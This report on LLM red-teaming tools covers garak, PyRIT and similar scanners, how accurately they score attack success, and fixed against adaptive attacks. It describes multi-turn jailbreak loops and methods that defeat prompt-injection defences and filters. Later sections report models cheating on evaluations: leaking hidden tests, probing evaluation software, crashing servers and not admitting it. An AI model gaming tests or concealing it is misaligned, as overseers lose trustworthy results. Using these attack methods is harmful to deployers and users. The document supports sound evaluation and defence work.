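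*Datasets* hold prompts and templates. A template is a known jailbreak with a gap in it, into which the tester puts her own request.

*Converters* change a prompt before it reaches the model. Simple ones swap letters for digits or use Morse code. Others use a language model to translate the prompt, change its tense or make it more persuasive. Some turn text into an image or speech. A tester can apply several in a row.

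*Scorers* rate the answers using rules, a trained classifier or a language model. They can return true or false, a category or a position on a scale, so a tester can record a partial failure, which garak's count of passes and failures doesn't capture.

*Memory* stores every exchange in a database, including both the original and converted forms of each prompt. If a translated and encoded prompt succeeds, the tester can see its original wording.

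*Orchestrators* combine the other parts into an attack. An orchestrator can simply convert and send a list of prompts, in which case PyRIT works much like a scanner. It can also run several models that plan and refine an attack over many turns.

### The attack loop

The simplest adaptive orchestrator needs three models: an attacker *A*, the target *M* and a scorer *J*. The tester writes a goal *g* and sets a maximum number of turns *T*. If *h* stands for the conversation so far, turn *t* goes like this:

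$$x_t = A(g, h_{t-1}), \qquad y_t = M(h_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad s_t = J(g, y_t)$$

The attacker writes a message, the target answers, and the scorer checks whether the answer achieves the goal. If it does, the loop stops and records a success. If not, the loop adds the exchange to the conversation and the attacker tries again, up to turn *T*.

Lopez Munoz and colleagues tried this on Gandalf, an online game from the security company Lakera. Players try to get a chatbot to reveal a password, and each of the ten levels adds defences. With GPT-4o as the attacker, PyRIT obtained the passwords for levels 1 to 4. Gandalf processes each message without access to earlier ones, whereas the attacker had a full history of its attempts, so it could keep trying without penalty.

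The experiment shows that the loop works, but it is weak evidence that the loop finds what simpler tests would miss. The paper presents it as a proof of concept on the four easiest levels, and in one example the attacker got the password with its first message. The attacker also had a good deal of human help, because the written goal suggested a role to play, an emotional tone and a way for the chatbot to disguise the password in its reply. Whoever wrote those hints already understood how such a chatbot fails, and a tester without that knowledge would have written a poorer goal.

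PyRIT includes several published methods that vary this pattern. Crescendo starts with harmless questions and moves towards the goal in small steps. Tree of Attacks with Pruning follows several lines of attack at once and drops the unpromising ones. Greedy Coordinate Gradient instead searches for a string of characters that, when added to a request, makes a model comply. The search needs access to a model's internal calculations, so testers run it on an open-weight model and hope that the string works on others.

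Adaptive attacks require more model calls than fixed ones. Each turn needs an answer from all three models, so 100 goals with a limit of five turns could take 1,500 calls. Sending 100 fixed prompts to the target and scoring the responses by keyword takes 100.

Multi-turn attacks also give the scorer more chances to be wrong. If it mistakes a harmless answer for a success 5% of the time, and its errors are independent, a five-turn conversation has a 23% chance of being recorded as a success even if every answer is harmless. Missing a real success matters less, because the attacker carries on and may succeed again. An adaptive attack can therefore look stronger than a fixed one partly because of scorer errors, unless someone checks the recorded successes. garak's GOAT probe uses a second scorer for the final verdict, and PyRIT users can rescore the conversations stored in memory.

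### Testing agents with PyRIT

PyRIT's loop was designed for systems that answer in text or images. In *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), the industry body Cloud Security Alliance and the AI security project OWASP AI Exchange examined how far PyRIT can test agents. They set it up with GPT-4 and Azure OpenAI models and compared its features with the requirements of their own guide to red-teaming agents.

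They put PyRIT's coverage at over 95% for the basic work of sending prompts, scoring answers and keeping records, 80% for testing how the model inside an agent responds to hostile prompts, and 40% for testing the agent as a whole system. These figures rate PyRIT's features, not the share of attacks it would detect. Coverage drops because PyRIT can read what the model writes but has no built-in way to check which tools an agent called, what it stored in its memory or what changed in other systems.

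The Cloud Security Alliance lists seven abilities specific to agents and rates three as supported, two as partly supported and two as unsupported. The unsupported ones are tracking an agent's internal state and testing several agents that work together. Results from even the supported ones need careful interpretation. In the Alliance's example of role escalation, PyRIT tells the model that it has been promoted to administrator and asks it to use its new powers, and a scorer checks whether the model refuses. In a well-built system, separate software controls those powers, so a model that plays along may not have gained any. The scorer would also pass a model that refuses but already has far too many permissions.

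The insurer could get round this by combining the two approaches. PyRIT's attacker would try to talk the claims agent into approving an invalid claim, and a custom scorer would then check the test database. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends connecting PyRIT to an agent's own records in this way, but someone has to write the connections. The Alliance describes a steep learning curve and expects an expert to choose the strategy, keep the attacks up to date and interpret the findings. Many commercial models refuse to write hostile prompts, so the expert also has to find an attacking model that will write them. The Alliance adds that users must build their own datasets because PyRIT has no official curated library of attack patterns. PyRIT does include jailbreak templates, so this complaint probably applies mostly to attacks on agents.

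### A hosted version for beginners

Microsoft's *Introducing AI Red Teaming Agent* (2025) announced a preview of a service that makes PyRIT easier to use by running its attacks from Azure AI Foundry, the company's platform for building AI applications. The customer names a target and selects easy, moderate or difficult attacks, or all three. A model Microsoft trained for the purpose writes the hostile prompts. Microsoft's own evaluators score the answers for a fee, and the customer gets a scorecard with attack success rates by risk type and attack difficulty.

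The customer doesn't have to find a model willing to generate attacks, choose converters or write a scorer, which is most of the work that makes PyRIT hard to use. But the service also removes much of what distinguished PyRIT from a scanner. At launch it tested for content safety, meaning harmful text, and its recommended attacks were meant to work in a single turn. Experts could still combine PyRIT's techniques themselves. The standard scan would show the compliance officer whether the chatbot could be pushed into hateful or violent language, but nothing about claims.

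Microsoft presents the service as a first pass. In its experience, the most effective approach is for automated tools to flag possible risks and expert teams to analyse them. A customer without such a team still gets the scorecard, and Microsoft suggests using it to help decide whether a system is ready for release.

### Who each tool suits

garak and PyRIT were designed for different users, and most of the differences between the tools follow from that. Derczynski and colleagues wanted "teams not conversant in machine learning", such as ordinary security staff, to be able to assess a model quickly. garak suits these teams because its library of probes comes with detectors already attached. Microsoft's red team wanted to automate its repetitive work so that its people could focus on the probing that needs judgement. PyRIT's separate components suit the red team because its members already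 know what they want to build.

The two tools have since become more alike. garak now has attackers that adapt and goals that users can write, and PyRIT has a hosted version with recommended attacks. The remaining difference is in their defaults. If the user makes no decisions, garak runs a broad set of known attacks, most of them unrelated to what the target is used for. PyRIT, without the hosted service, does nothing until someone chooses a target, a goal and a scorer. A beginner will get results sooner from garak, but PyRIT makes users think about what would count as a failure.

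Other tools mix these approaches. Giskard, which sells AI testing, offers a free scanner and a paid platform. In *New LLM vulnerability scanner for dynamic & multi-turn Red Teaming*, Rivera Campos (2025) contrasts the free scanner's "basic heuristic testing" with the platform's more than 40 adaptive probes. According to Giskard's *Release Notes*, in November 2026 the company added audits that analyze how a customer's agent behaves and tailor attacks to its particular use. Promptfoo, a testing tool for developers of AI applications, adopted the GOAT method in November 2024 (Promptfoo, 2024), well before garak did. Meta's CyberSecEval is a collection of tests for cybersecurity risks.

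| Tool | What the user gets | Adaptive attacks | Main demand on the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak | A library of probes with matching detectors | Yes, but GOAT and Agent Breaker are off by default | Deciding which failures matter |
| PyRIT | Parts for building attacks | Yes, through orchestrators | Designing the test and choosing the models |
| Giskard | A free basic scanner and a paid platform | On the paid platform | Paying for the adaptive tests |
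| Promptfoo | A test tool for AI applications, with ready-made attacks | Yes, including GOAT | Describing the application and its risks |
| CyberSecEval | Test sets on cybersecurity, such as insecure code and help with attacks | Mostly fixed | Judging whether the tests fit the use |

Vendors often compare these tools by the number of attacks they contain. The makers of Augustus, a rival scanner, count more than 160 types of probe in garak, 119 plugins and 36 strategies in Promptfoo, and more than 210 probes in their own product. These totals don't measure the same thing. Promptfoo's plugins and strategies can in principle be combined into over 4,000 pairings, while a single garak probe may contain one prompt or thousands. The insurer also couldn't learn from these counts whether any of the attacks resembles a customer telling a persuasive story about a cancelled flight.

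## Experiments on whether the tools score answers correctly

Adding attacks to a scanner doesn't make it better if it misjudges which ones worked. Two studies from Fujitsu's research division, published in 2024 and 2026, measured how often open-source scanners make this mistake. The later study extends the earlier one but isn't an independent check on it, because two researchers worked on both.

### Four scanners in 2024

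For *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (2024), Brokman, Hofman and colleagues ran garak, PyRIT, Giskard and CyberSecEval against four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, with about 5,000 prompts in all. They labelled 1,045 answers by hand and compared the labels with the scanners' scores. Every scanner made mistakes. The worst case was a group of garak attacks on the model Command R, where the scorers misjudged 37% of the successful attacks.

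That figure is based on only 90 labelled garak answers from that group of attacks. The researchers also left out every answer whose outcome was ambiguous, which probably made the scorers look better than they were.

One of Giskard's rules counted the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal, so it passed an answer in which the model said it was willing to produce unethical content. A garak rule missed a reply because the reply lacked a colon. Model-based scorers made stranger errors. In a PyRIT test, the target refused a request, then explained how to hide one's tracks online in the second half of its reply. The scorer's explanation mentioned this advice, but the scorer still passed the reply because any refusal counted as a pass. Giskard failed a chatbot that had properly refused to explain how to hack a school's computers, because another model in the test had invented a requirement that the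 chatbot offer users a way to report problems.

These results are out of date, because the study used garak 0.9 and PyRIT 0.2 and both tools have changed a great deal since. Brokman and colleagues rated PyRIT's scorers the most reliable, but their ranking of the scanners is doubtful because some of the error figures behind it are below 1% and look like proportions printed as percentages.

### Changing garak's scorer and nothing else

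*When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) reports a better-controlled experiment on a much newer version of garak, 0.13.2, in which 82% of the built-in scorers were rule-based. The researchers sent attacks from 25 categories to three models (Mistral Small, Command A and GPT-5-mini), with up to 100 prompts per category, and repeated each scan three times, producing about 23,000 answers. They scored the same answers with garak's default scorers and with a language model, Grok-4.1, which had general instructions for recognising a successful attack. Any difference in the verdicts therefore came from the scorers.

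The 23,000 answers provide less evidence than 23,000 independent answers would. The researchers set the models to answer in nearly the same way each time, so the three scans largely repeat one another. The scans cover at most 7,500 different pairings of prompt and model.

Garak's default scorers and Grok-4.1 disagreed on more than 5% of answers in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half of the answers in six. These disagreements don't necessarily change the attack success rate, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. They also don't show which scorer is wrong, so the researchers had a third model, GPT-5.2, judge the answers in those 22 categories and treated its verdicts as correct. Garak's default scorers matched its verdicts 72% of the time, and Grok-4.1 matched them 89% of the time.

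| Attack category | Accuracy of garak's default scorer | Accuracy of Grok-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 2.0% | 93.7% |
| MalwareGen | 20.7% | 95.3% |
| Divergence | 37.0% | 100.0% |
| DAN | 65.7% | 92.3% |
| Topic | 51.2% | 59.5% |
| Encoding | 71.7% | 73.7% |
| TAP | 82.1% | 74.6% |
| Leak Replay | 88.0% | 79.0% |
| Average of all 22 categories | 72.4% | 89.3% |

The top three rows supply about 60% of the average gain. Without them, the default scorers average 81% and Grok-4.1 averages 88%, a gap of seven points instead of 17. The scorer for Misleading attacks was wrong 98% of the time, so reversing its verdicts would make it almost always right. The rule's verdicts and GPT-5.2's were probably based on different definitions of success, and a developer might be able to fix a problem like this by correcting one rule. Misleading attacks also supplied some of the labels behind the 37% figure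 from 2024.

The rules did better than Grok-4.1 in four categories: TAP, Leak Replay, ANSI Escape and AV Spam Scanning, though the last two were nearly ties. Rules suit tests where success means that an exact string appears in the answer, such as tests for memorised text. Topic and Encoding are harder for both kinds of scorer. Erez and colleagues suggest that when both do badly, the attack may lack a clear definition of success, in which case its developers should rewrite or remove it.

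Most of the improvement in scoring accuracy cost little. Generating the answers for one full scan cost between $14 and $15 (the paper gives both $14.38 and $14.86), and having Grok-4.1 score all 22 categories added $5.25. The researchers replaced the default scorers with Grok-4.1 one at a time, starting with those that would gain the most. The first few replacements raised accuracy from 72% to 81.9% for an extra 15 cents, and the next group raised it to 88.6% for $1.66. Accuracy peaked at 89.9% after 17 replacements, then fell to 89.3% as the model took over categories where the default rules had been more accurate.

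A small developer could easily afford this. But they would have to know which scorers to replace, and the researchers chose the order of replacement using GPT-5.2's verdicts on the same answers. Adding more scorers didn't solve the problem either. A majority vote of Grok-4.1, GPT-4o and Microsoft's Phi-4 was right 88.1% of the time, slightly less often than Grok-4.1 alone.

### The reference was also a model

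The 72% and 89% figures measure agreement with GPT-5.2, which can also be wrong. To check its labels, the study's first author labelled 200 of the answers and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93%. In ten of the 14 disagreements, GPT-5.2 had labelled the answer a successful attack and the author had not.

This check is useful but limited. The 200 answers are spread over 25 categories, and about eight per category is too few to confirm any single row of the table. Nobody else labelled the answers, so there is no measure of how often two people would disagree. The two language models may also score the same answers wrongly, in which case Grok-4.1 would look more accurate because it made the same mistakes as GPT-5.2.

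If GPT-5.2 is wrong on 7% of answers, and every one of those errors favours Grok-4.1 over the default scorer, the real gain is about three points (17 − 2 × 7) rather than 17. The error rate is doubled because each error wrongly marks Grok-4.1 as right and the default scorer as wrong. This is an extreme case, so a model-based scorer probably still does better on average, but the size of the improvement is much less certain.

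### How errors distort the reported rate

Suppose a scorer catches 63% of successful attacks, as in the worst case from 2024, and wrongly flags 10% of failed ones (an assumed figure). If 100 of 1,000 attacks succeed, the scorer flags 63 of those, plus 90 of the 900 that failed. The tool reports an attack success rate of 15.3%, when the true rate is 10%.

In general, let *θ* be the true rate and *p* the rate that the tool reports. The scorer's sensitivity, *q*₁, is the share of successful attacks that it flags. Its specificity, *q*₀, is the share of failed attacks that it correctly leaves unflagged. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the relation between them:

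$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

With *q*₁ = 0.63 and *q*₀ = 0.90, the tool would report these rates:

| True attack success rate | Reported rate | Share of flagged answers that are real successes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| 10% | 15.3% | 41% |
| 20% | 20.6% | 61% |
| 50% | 36.5% | 86% |

The reported rate is too high for safer models and too low for less safe ones. It is about right when the true rate is near 21%, because the false alarms and missed successes then cancel out. The errors also make the differences between models look smaller. A model that fails twice as often as another (20% against 10%) appears to fail only a third more often.

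The order in this table is still correct because the scorer makes errors at the same rates on every model. If its error rates vary between models, the order can reverse. Suppose the scorer catches 63% of real successes on each of two chatbots. The first has a true rate of 10% but refuses in long, chatty replies, so the scorer wrongly flags 15% of its harmless answers. The second has a true rate of 15% but refuses tersely, so the scorer wrongly flags only 5%. The tool would report 19.8% for the first and 13.7% for the second, and a buyer comparing the two scans would choose the less safe chatbot.

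### Correcting the rate

A tester who knows the scorer's error rates can solve the equation for the true rate. The result is a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect medical screening tests:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

The insurer's compliance officer can calculate her phrase list's sensitivity and specificity because she read all 200 of her chatbot's answers. The list caught 18 of the 24 promises, so its sensitivity is 75%. It wrongly flagged 12 of the other 176 answers, so its specificity is 93.2%. Putting these into the formula with the reported rate of 15% gives 12%, the same rate she found by reading.

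The formula is more useful for comparing one test with the next. Suppose she rewrites the chatbot's instructions and repeats the test, and the phrase list now flags 9% of the answers. Judging by the raw figures, she seems to have removed two-fifths of the problem. The corrected rate has fallen from 12% to about 3%, so she may have removed three-quarters of it. With so few answers, the true rate could still be anywhere from zero to about 11%, and she should report that range.

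To use the correction, a tester needs a calibration set of answers that both a person and the scorer have judged. The set must include answers the scorer did not flag, which garak's hit log omits. In the 10% example above, a tester who removed the false alarms from the hit log would get a rate of 6.3%, which is too low.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, worked out how many labels the correction requires. The uncertainty in the corrected rate comes from the *n* answers in the test, the *m*₀ labelled failures and the *m*₁ labelled successes:

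$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\theta}) \approx \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\hat{\theta})^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \hat{\theta}^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

In one example, a scorer with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity needs about 200 labelled answers to narrow the 95% confidence interval to less than ten percentage points, even if the test is unlimited in size. Software for running more tests doesn't help beyond a certain point, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the labels.

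For the weaker scorer in the 10% example, correcting the scorer's rate gives a less precise estimate than ignoring the scorer. With 1,000 attacks and 200 labelled answers, half of them successes, the corrected rate is about 10%, but the interval runs from about zero to 20%. If the tester instead read 200 answers picked at random and ignored the scorer, the interval would be roughly 6% to 14%.

Lee and colleagues derive a general condition for when a scorer is worth using. At a true rate of 10%, the scorer must be right about 93% of the time on both successes and failures for correcting its results to work better than using the same labels to estimate the rate directly. They tested seven model-based scorers on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose the better of two answers, and none met the condition. GPT-4.1-mini, a fairly small model, met it on an easier dataset. These tests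 measured general answer quality, so they don't show how well the same models would score answers to attacks.

The correction's main advantage is that a tester could in principle reuse the same calibration set for every later scan, whereas reading 200 answers measures only one chatbot on one day. Reuse requires the scorer to misjudge successes and failures at the same rates each time. Lee and colleagues show that if it does, the correction still works when the new model fails more or less often than the old one. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) calls this assumption of constant error rates judge invariance. It also describes an alternative correction, PPI++, which needs fresh labels for each model.

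### Scorers that fail on attacked answers

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), by researchers at the Technical University of Munich, the Canadian institute Mila and elsewhere, found that scorers' accuracy varies with the attack, the model and the subject of the request. The study compared four published safety scorers with 6,642 human labels, on answers from four open-weight models under five kinds of attack. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, where guessing would be right half the time, the scorers' average accuracy was between 53% and 57% (the paper gives both figures). The HarmBench scorer was right 45% of the time on plain requests to one model and 58% on plain requests to another.

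Correcting for scoring errors is very unlikely to give a useful estimate with a scorer this weak. At 57% accuracy on balanced data, *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1 is only 0.14, and the correction divides by this number, which multiplies any error in the reported rate by about seven.

The four scorers were tested on unusually hard answers, so these results don't show that every model-based scorer performs at about chance. The researchers used another scorer, StrongREJECT, to select the answers, and people labelled only those it had flagged as harmful. Of these, 5,205 were harmless and 1,437 were harmful. (The paper attaches the percentages to the wrong groups.) Most of the answers are therefore ones that StrongREJECT had scored wrongly, and the collection leaves out the plain refusals, which are easy to score and make up most of an ordinary scan. This probably explains much of the difference from the 89%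 that Erez and colleagues found. The four scorers are also small, specialised models, older than Grok-4.1.

The paper is most convincing on attacks that make many attempts. Best-of-N, for example, sends up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of a request, and testers usually record a success if the scorer flags any of the answers. A scorer that wrongly flags even one in 1,000 harmless answers can therefore record a success for an attack that failed. In one comparison, Best-of-N looked like the strongest attack before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the weakest afterwards. Their correction can only lower success rates, because they had no labels for answers that StrongREJECT missed. Even so, the reversal is a strong reason not to rank attacks by a tool's uncorrected success rates.

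For several kinds of request, the four scorers were almost unanimous and still wrong. A tester who runs a few of them and trusts the answers they agree on may therefore be accepting an error they share.

### The same problem in agentic tests

Agentic tests have a similar weakness. A scorer that only checks for a hidden flag records a success even if the model got the flag in a way the test's designers didn't intend.

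In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks to estimate its time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent program. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model's trial submissions contained hidden code that revealed the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

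METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| What METR did with the detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted it as failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The largest estimate is about 24 times the smallest, though both come from the same runs of the same model. METR doesn't consider any of the estimates a robust measurement.

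More careful labelling can't fully solve this. A person who reads the transcript can usually tell that a model cheated, but not whether it would have solved the task without cheating. Counting the run as either a failure or a success requires an assumption about that. Leaving such runs out avoids the assumption, but it left METR with no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks.

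METR still concluded that the model was not far beyond others of its time. Because the scoring had failed, METR, an independent evaluator, had to rely partly on the long-term trend and partly on benchmark scores shared by OpenAI, the model's developer. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

The following month, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported cheating in all of the Institute's cyber capability evaluations, which are capture-the-flag tasks. Every model the Institute examined for this tried to cheat at least some of the time. Some searched the internet for solutions, while others attacked machines outside the exercise or probed the evaluation software to see whether it would leak the answer. The Institute found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more. The Decoder's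 *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* counts five models from OpenAI and Anthropic and gives a cheating rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

The rates count attempts to cheat, which the Institute found with a language model that reads transcripts. Its staff revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against cheating found by hand. They treat the rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. Asking the models was not a good substitute because they did not reliably admit what they had done, and less than half the time they described it as wrong. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either.

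AISI says its staff also read transcripts by hand for all the capability results it publishes, and that, to its knowledge, no successful cheating has inflated them. This review takes time, which AISI may not always have before a model's release.

In one set of records, successful cheating looks much rarer than attempted cheating. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, searched old test logs at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American counterpart of the British institute. On Cybench, a public collection of hacking challenges, models succeeded by cheating in at least 0.3% of the logs, usually by finding the answer online. On CVE-Bench, an internal test, the figure was at least 4.8%. Models were supposed to exploit a particular security flaw, but some flooded the server with traffic until it crashed, and the scorer counted this as a success.

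The range from 0.3% to 4.8% suggests that the results depend heavily on how each test is built. Denying internet access would remove the first problem, but fixing the second requires a better scorer. METR likewise suspects that the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats. Everyone who runs a shared agentic test gets the same loopholes, and a more capable model may find ones that nobody noticed when the test was new.

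### What testers can do about it

Brokman and colleagues proposed a quality standard under which a scanner counts as able to detect a weakness only if its scorer meets a set accuracy threshold on that type of attack, however many prompts the scanner has for it. Tools compared by their number of attacks would look much less capable under this standard.

For attacks that make many attempts, *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first. If the scorer's flags are often wrong, a single flag is weak evidence that the attack worked, but a person can quickly check five or ten flagged answers. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) released a tool from the research organisation RAND for testing model-based scorers before anyone relies on them.

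The AI Security Institute (AISI) has a more general method for checking model-based scorers. Researchers usually calculate how often a scorer agrees with a person, but they can't tell from that number why the two disagree. AISI's *LLM judges on trial* lists several known biases of these scorers, which tend to favour answers from their own family of models, longer answers, and answers in a certain style or with certain keywords. These biases don't cancel out over a large test, whereas random errors partly do.

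Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, set out the Institute's framework, which estimates these biases and the test result together in one statistical model. Suppose the compliance officer has two versions of her chatbot, and both she and a model-based scorer have judged answers from each. She could describe the chance that an answer gets a "fail" like this:

$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{fail}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 G + \beta_2 V + \beta_3\, G V$$

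Here *G* is +1 if the scorer gave the verdict and −1 if she did, and *V* is +1 for the new chatbot and −1 for the old one. The logit is a standard transformation that lets a sum of effects describe a probability. If *β*₁ is above zero, the scorer is stricter than she is. *β*₂ compares the two chatbots. *β*₃ shows whether the gap between her and the scorer differs between the chatbots, for instance because the scorer favours a chatbot built on its own model family. If *β*₃ shows a clear effect, she has reason not to use the same error rates for both versions. She could add answer length to the equation to see whether the scorer favours long replies.

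The method is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each effect. With 50 labelled answers the ranges would be wide, which would usefully show how uncertain the estimates are. Dubois and colleagues also show how to handle scores from 1 to 10, several graders at once, and questions that some graders mark more harshly than others. They released the models in a free package called HiBayes.

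All of their worked examples use simulated data, so they show how the method works and that it can find biases like those the researchers built in, but not how biased real scorers are. The framework measures how the scorer differs from a person, but doesn't establish that the person is right. Choosing between models and interpreting the effects also takes some statistical training, which many of garak's intended users don't have.

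For agentic tests, Hamin and Edelman recommend closing loopholes in the task, stating the rules clearly in the prompt, and agreeing on which resources, such as the internet, the agent may use in each shared test. They also advise reviewing transcripts, using a language model to narrow down what people have to read.

Nearly all of these remedies need someone who can recognise a correct verdict. The insurer has such a person, and she could label 200 answers in an afternoon. People who can judge whether instructions for a cyberattack or a dangerous chemical would work are much harder to find. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* marked an answer as harmful if the model went along with the request, whether or not its instructions would work.

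## Experiments comparing fixed tests with adaptive testing

Even with perfect scoring, a test's results depend on its prompts. A scan with a library of known attacks measures how a chatbot responds to those attacks. A determined attacker would study the chatbot, drop whatever fails and keep trying, so a clean scan may be weak evidence of how well the chatbot would resist that attacker. Several experiments have tried to measure the difference between fixed and adaptive testing, though most change more than one thing at a time.

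### The same defences under both kinds of attack

The most direct comparison is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions. They attacked 12 existing defences for language models, some meant to stop jailbreaks and others meant to stop prompt injection through emails or documents that an AI agent reads. The defences' developers had mostly tested them with fixed collections of attacks, or with general-purpose automated attacks that used little computing power, and most had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers instead chose and tuned an attack for each defence, with no limit on computing power. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

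For three of the defences, the fixed and adaptive attacks can be compared closely because both ran on AgentDojo, a public set of tasks for agents that use tools such as email and calendars.

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of fixed attacks | Success rate of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text that the model should trust | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after any outside text | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
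| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 2% | 96% |

The researchers ran both tests themselves for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, but the 2% figure comes from MetaSecAlign's developers. The researchers also checked the successful attacks by hand, so scorer errors are unlikely to explain the increase.

Four other defences were filters, separate models that inspect text and block whatever looks like an attack. The adaptive attack got past three of them, including Google's commercial product Model Armor, more than 90% of the time, and past the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. These rates can't be used to rank the defences, because the researchers used different benchmarks and attacks for different defences.

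Defences that added or rearranged instructions seemed to do very little. Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with these defences and the kinds that worked without them. A carefully tuned instruction could block a fixed set of attacks but leave the model open to others. If the insurer's compliance officer rewrites the chatbot's instructions until none of her 40 prompts produces a promise, she has shown only that the new instructions handle those 40 prompts. She needs new prompts to find out whether the instructions handle anything else.

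### Adapting, trying more often and knowing the system

The adaptive attackers had several advantages, including many more attempts, so the jump from 1% to 95% doesn't measure the effect of adapting alone. One of the automated methods made 160 attempts per test case, in 32 sessions of five, and learned from the results as it went. Even a weak attack is likely to work at least once in 160 independent attempts, but repeats of a fixed prompt are far from independent, so repetition alone probably can't explain the gap. Giving the fixed attacks as many attempts as the adaptive ones would show how much of the gap repetition explains.

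The attackers also had information that an outsider may lack. When they attacked a filter, they saw its verdict and confidence score after each attempt, which told them whether they were getting closer. For one defence, MELON, the researchers measured how much it helped to know the design. MELON runs an agent twice, the second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and looks for actions that appear in both runs. An automated attack succeeded 76% of the time with no information about this design and 95% of the time with full knowledge of it.

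Nasr and colleagues use "adaptive" more strictly than most toolmakers do. PyRIT's attack loop is adaptive in the ordinary sense, but PyRIT comes with general-purpose methods such as Tree of Attacks with Pruning. The researchers object to evaluating a defence by running such methods unchanged on a small budget, because an attacker who knows that a chatbot has a filter will aim at the filter. By this standard, garak's GOAT probe, with its default limit of five turns, is a fairly weak adaptive test.

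The experiment shows that these defences can be broken, which was its only aim. It doesn't estimate what an attack would cost or how many real attackers would attempt one. The 1% figure may be roughly right for people who copy known attacks from the internet, and Nasr and colleagues accept that filters have practical value against unsophisticated attackers.

### People against automated search

The researchers also held an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. It had 40 challenges, built from different combinations of defences, models and AgentDojo tasks. Participants wrote text for an agent to read, then watched its reasoning and actions. At least one participant broke each challenge. On a subset that the automated search also attempted, the search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the participants collectively succeeded in 100%.

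The result shows that the automated search missed attacks that people could find, so a system can pass an automated adaptive test even though a crowd would break it. It doesn't show that a typical participant would beat the search. Counting the participants together favours them heavily, because one success by any of several hundred people is enough. An insurer choosing between a tool and a single consultant therefore can't infer much from the result.

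### What a larger token budget reveals

In an agentic evaluation, the model under test does the adapting, and its token budget limits how long it can keep trying. Researchers can change the budget without changing the model or the tasks, which isolates the effect of effort better than the experiments on defences do.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, reported in March 2026, compared how models performed on hacking tasks with different budgets. AISI and the security company Irregular each tested models released before and during November 2025 on some of their own private tasks. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns. They estimate that recent models can make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allow. Older models also solved more tasks with larger budgets, but gained less. About 8% of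 AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

AISI found that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount. If *S* is the success rate and *B* the budget, then over the range tested:

$$S(B) \approx a + b\log_2 B$$

Going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens is a little over four doublings. If the pattern continued, the next gain of the same size would require going to a billion tokens. A tester who stops at 2.5 million because the curve looks flat may be seeing the effect of plotting tokens on a linear scale instead of a logarithmic one.

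The Institute then extended the work to other fields. AISI's *More compute, more capability* gives these results:

| Tasks | Change in budget (tokens) | Change in measured capability |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering (TerminalBench 2.0, SWE-Bench Pro) | 1 million to 10 million | About 25% higher |
| Maths and academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 1 million to 5 million | About 22% higher |
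| AISI's hacking tasks, most capable models | 2.5 million to 50 million | Time horizon up from about 2 hours to 14 |
| AISI's hacking tasks, one recent model | 2.5 million to 50 million | Time horizon up from about 40 minutes to 4 hours |
| Healthcare (HealthBench) | Up to the usual budget and beyond | Scores levelled off within the usual budget |

The time horizons here are for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, whereas METR's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol used 50%. In its earlier work with budgets of 2.5 million tokens, AISI estimated that the horizon for hacking tasks was doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, the increase from two hours to 14 would take about 13 months. A test of today's best model with a small token budget could therefore give the same result as a test with a large budget would have given a year ago.

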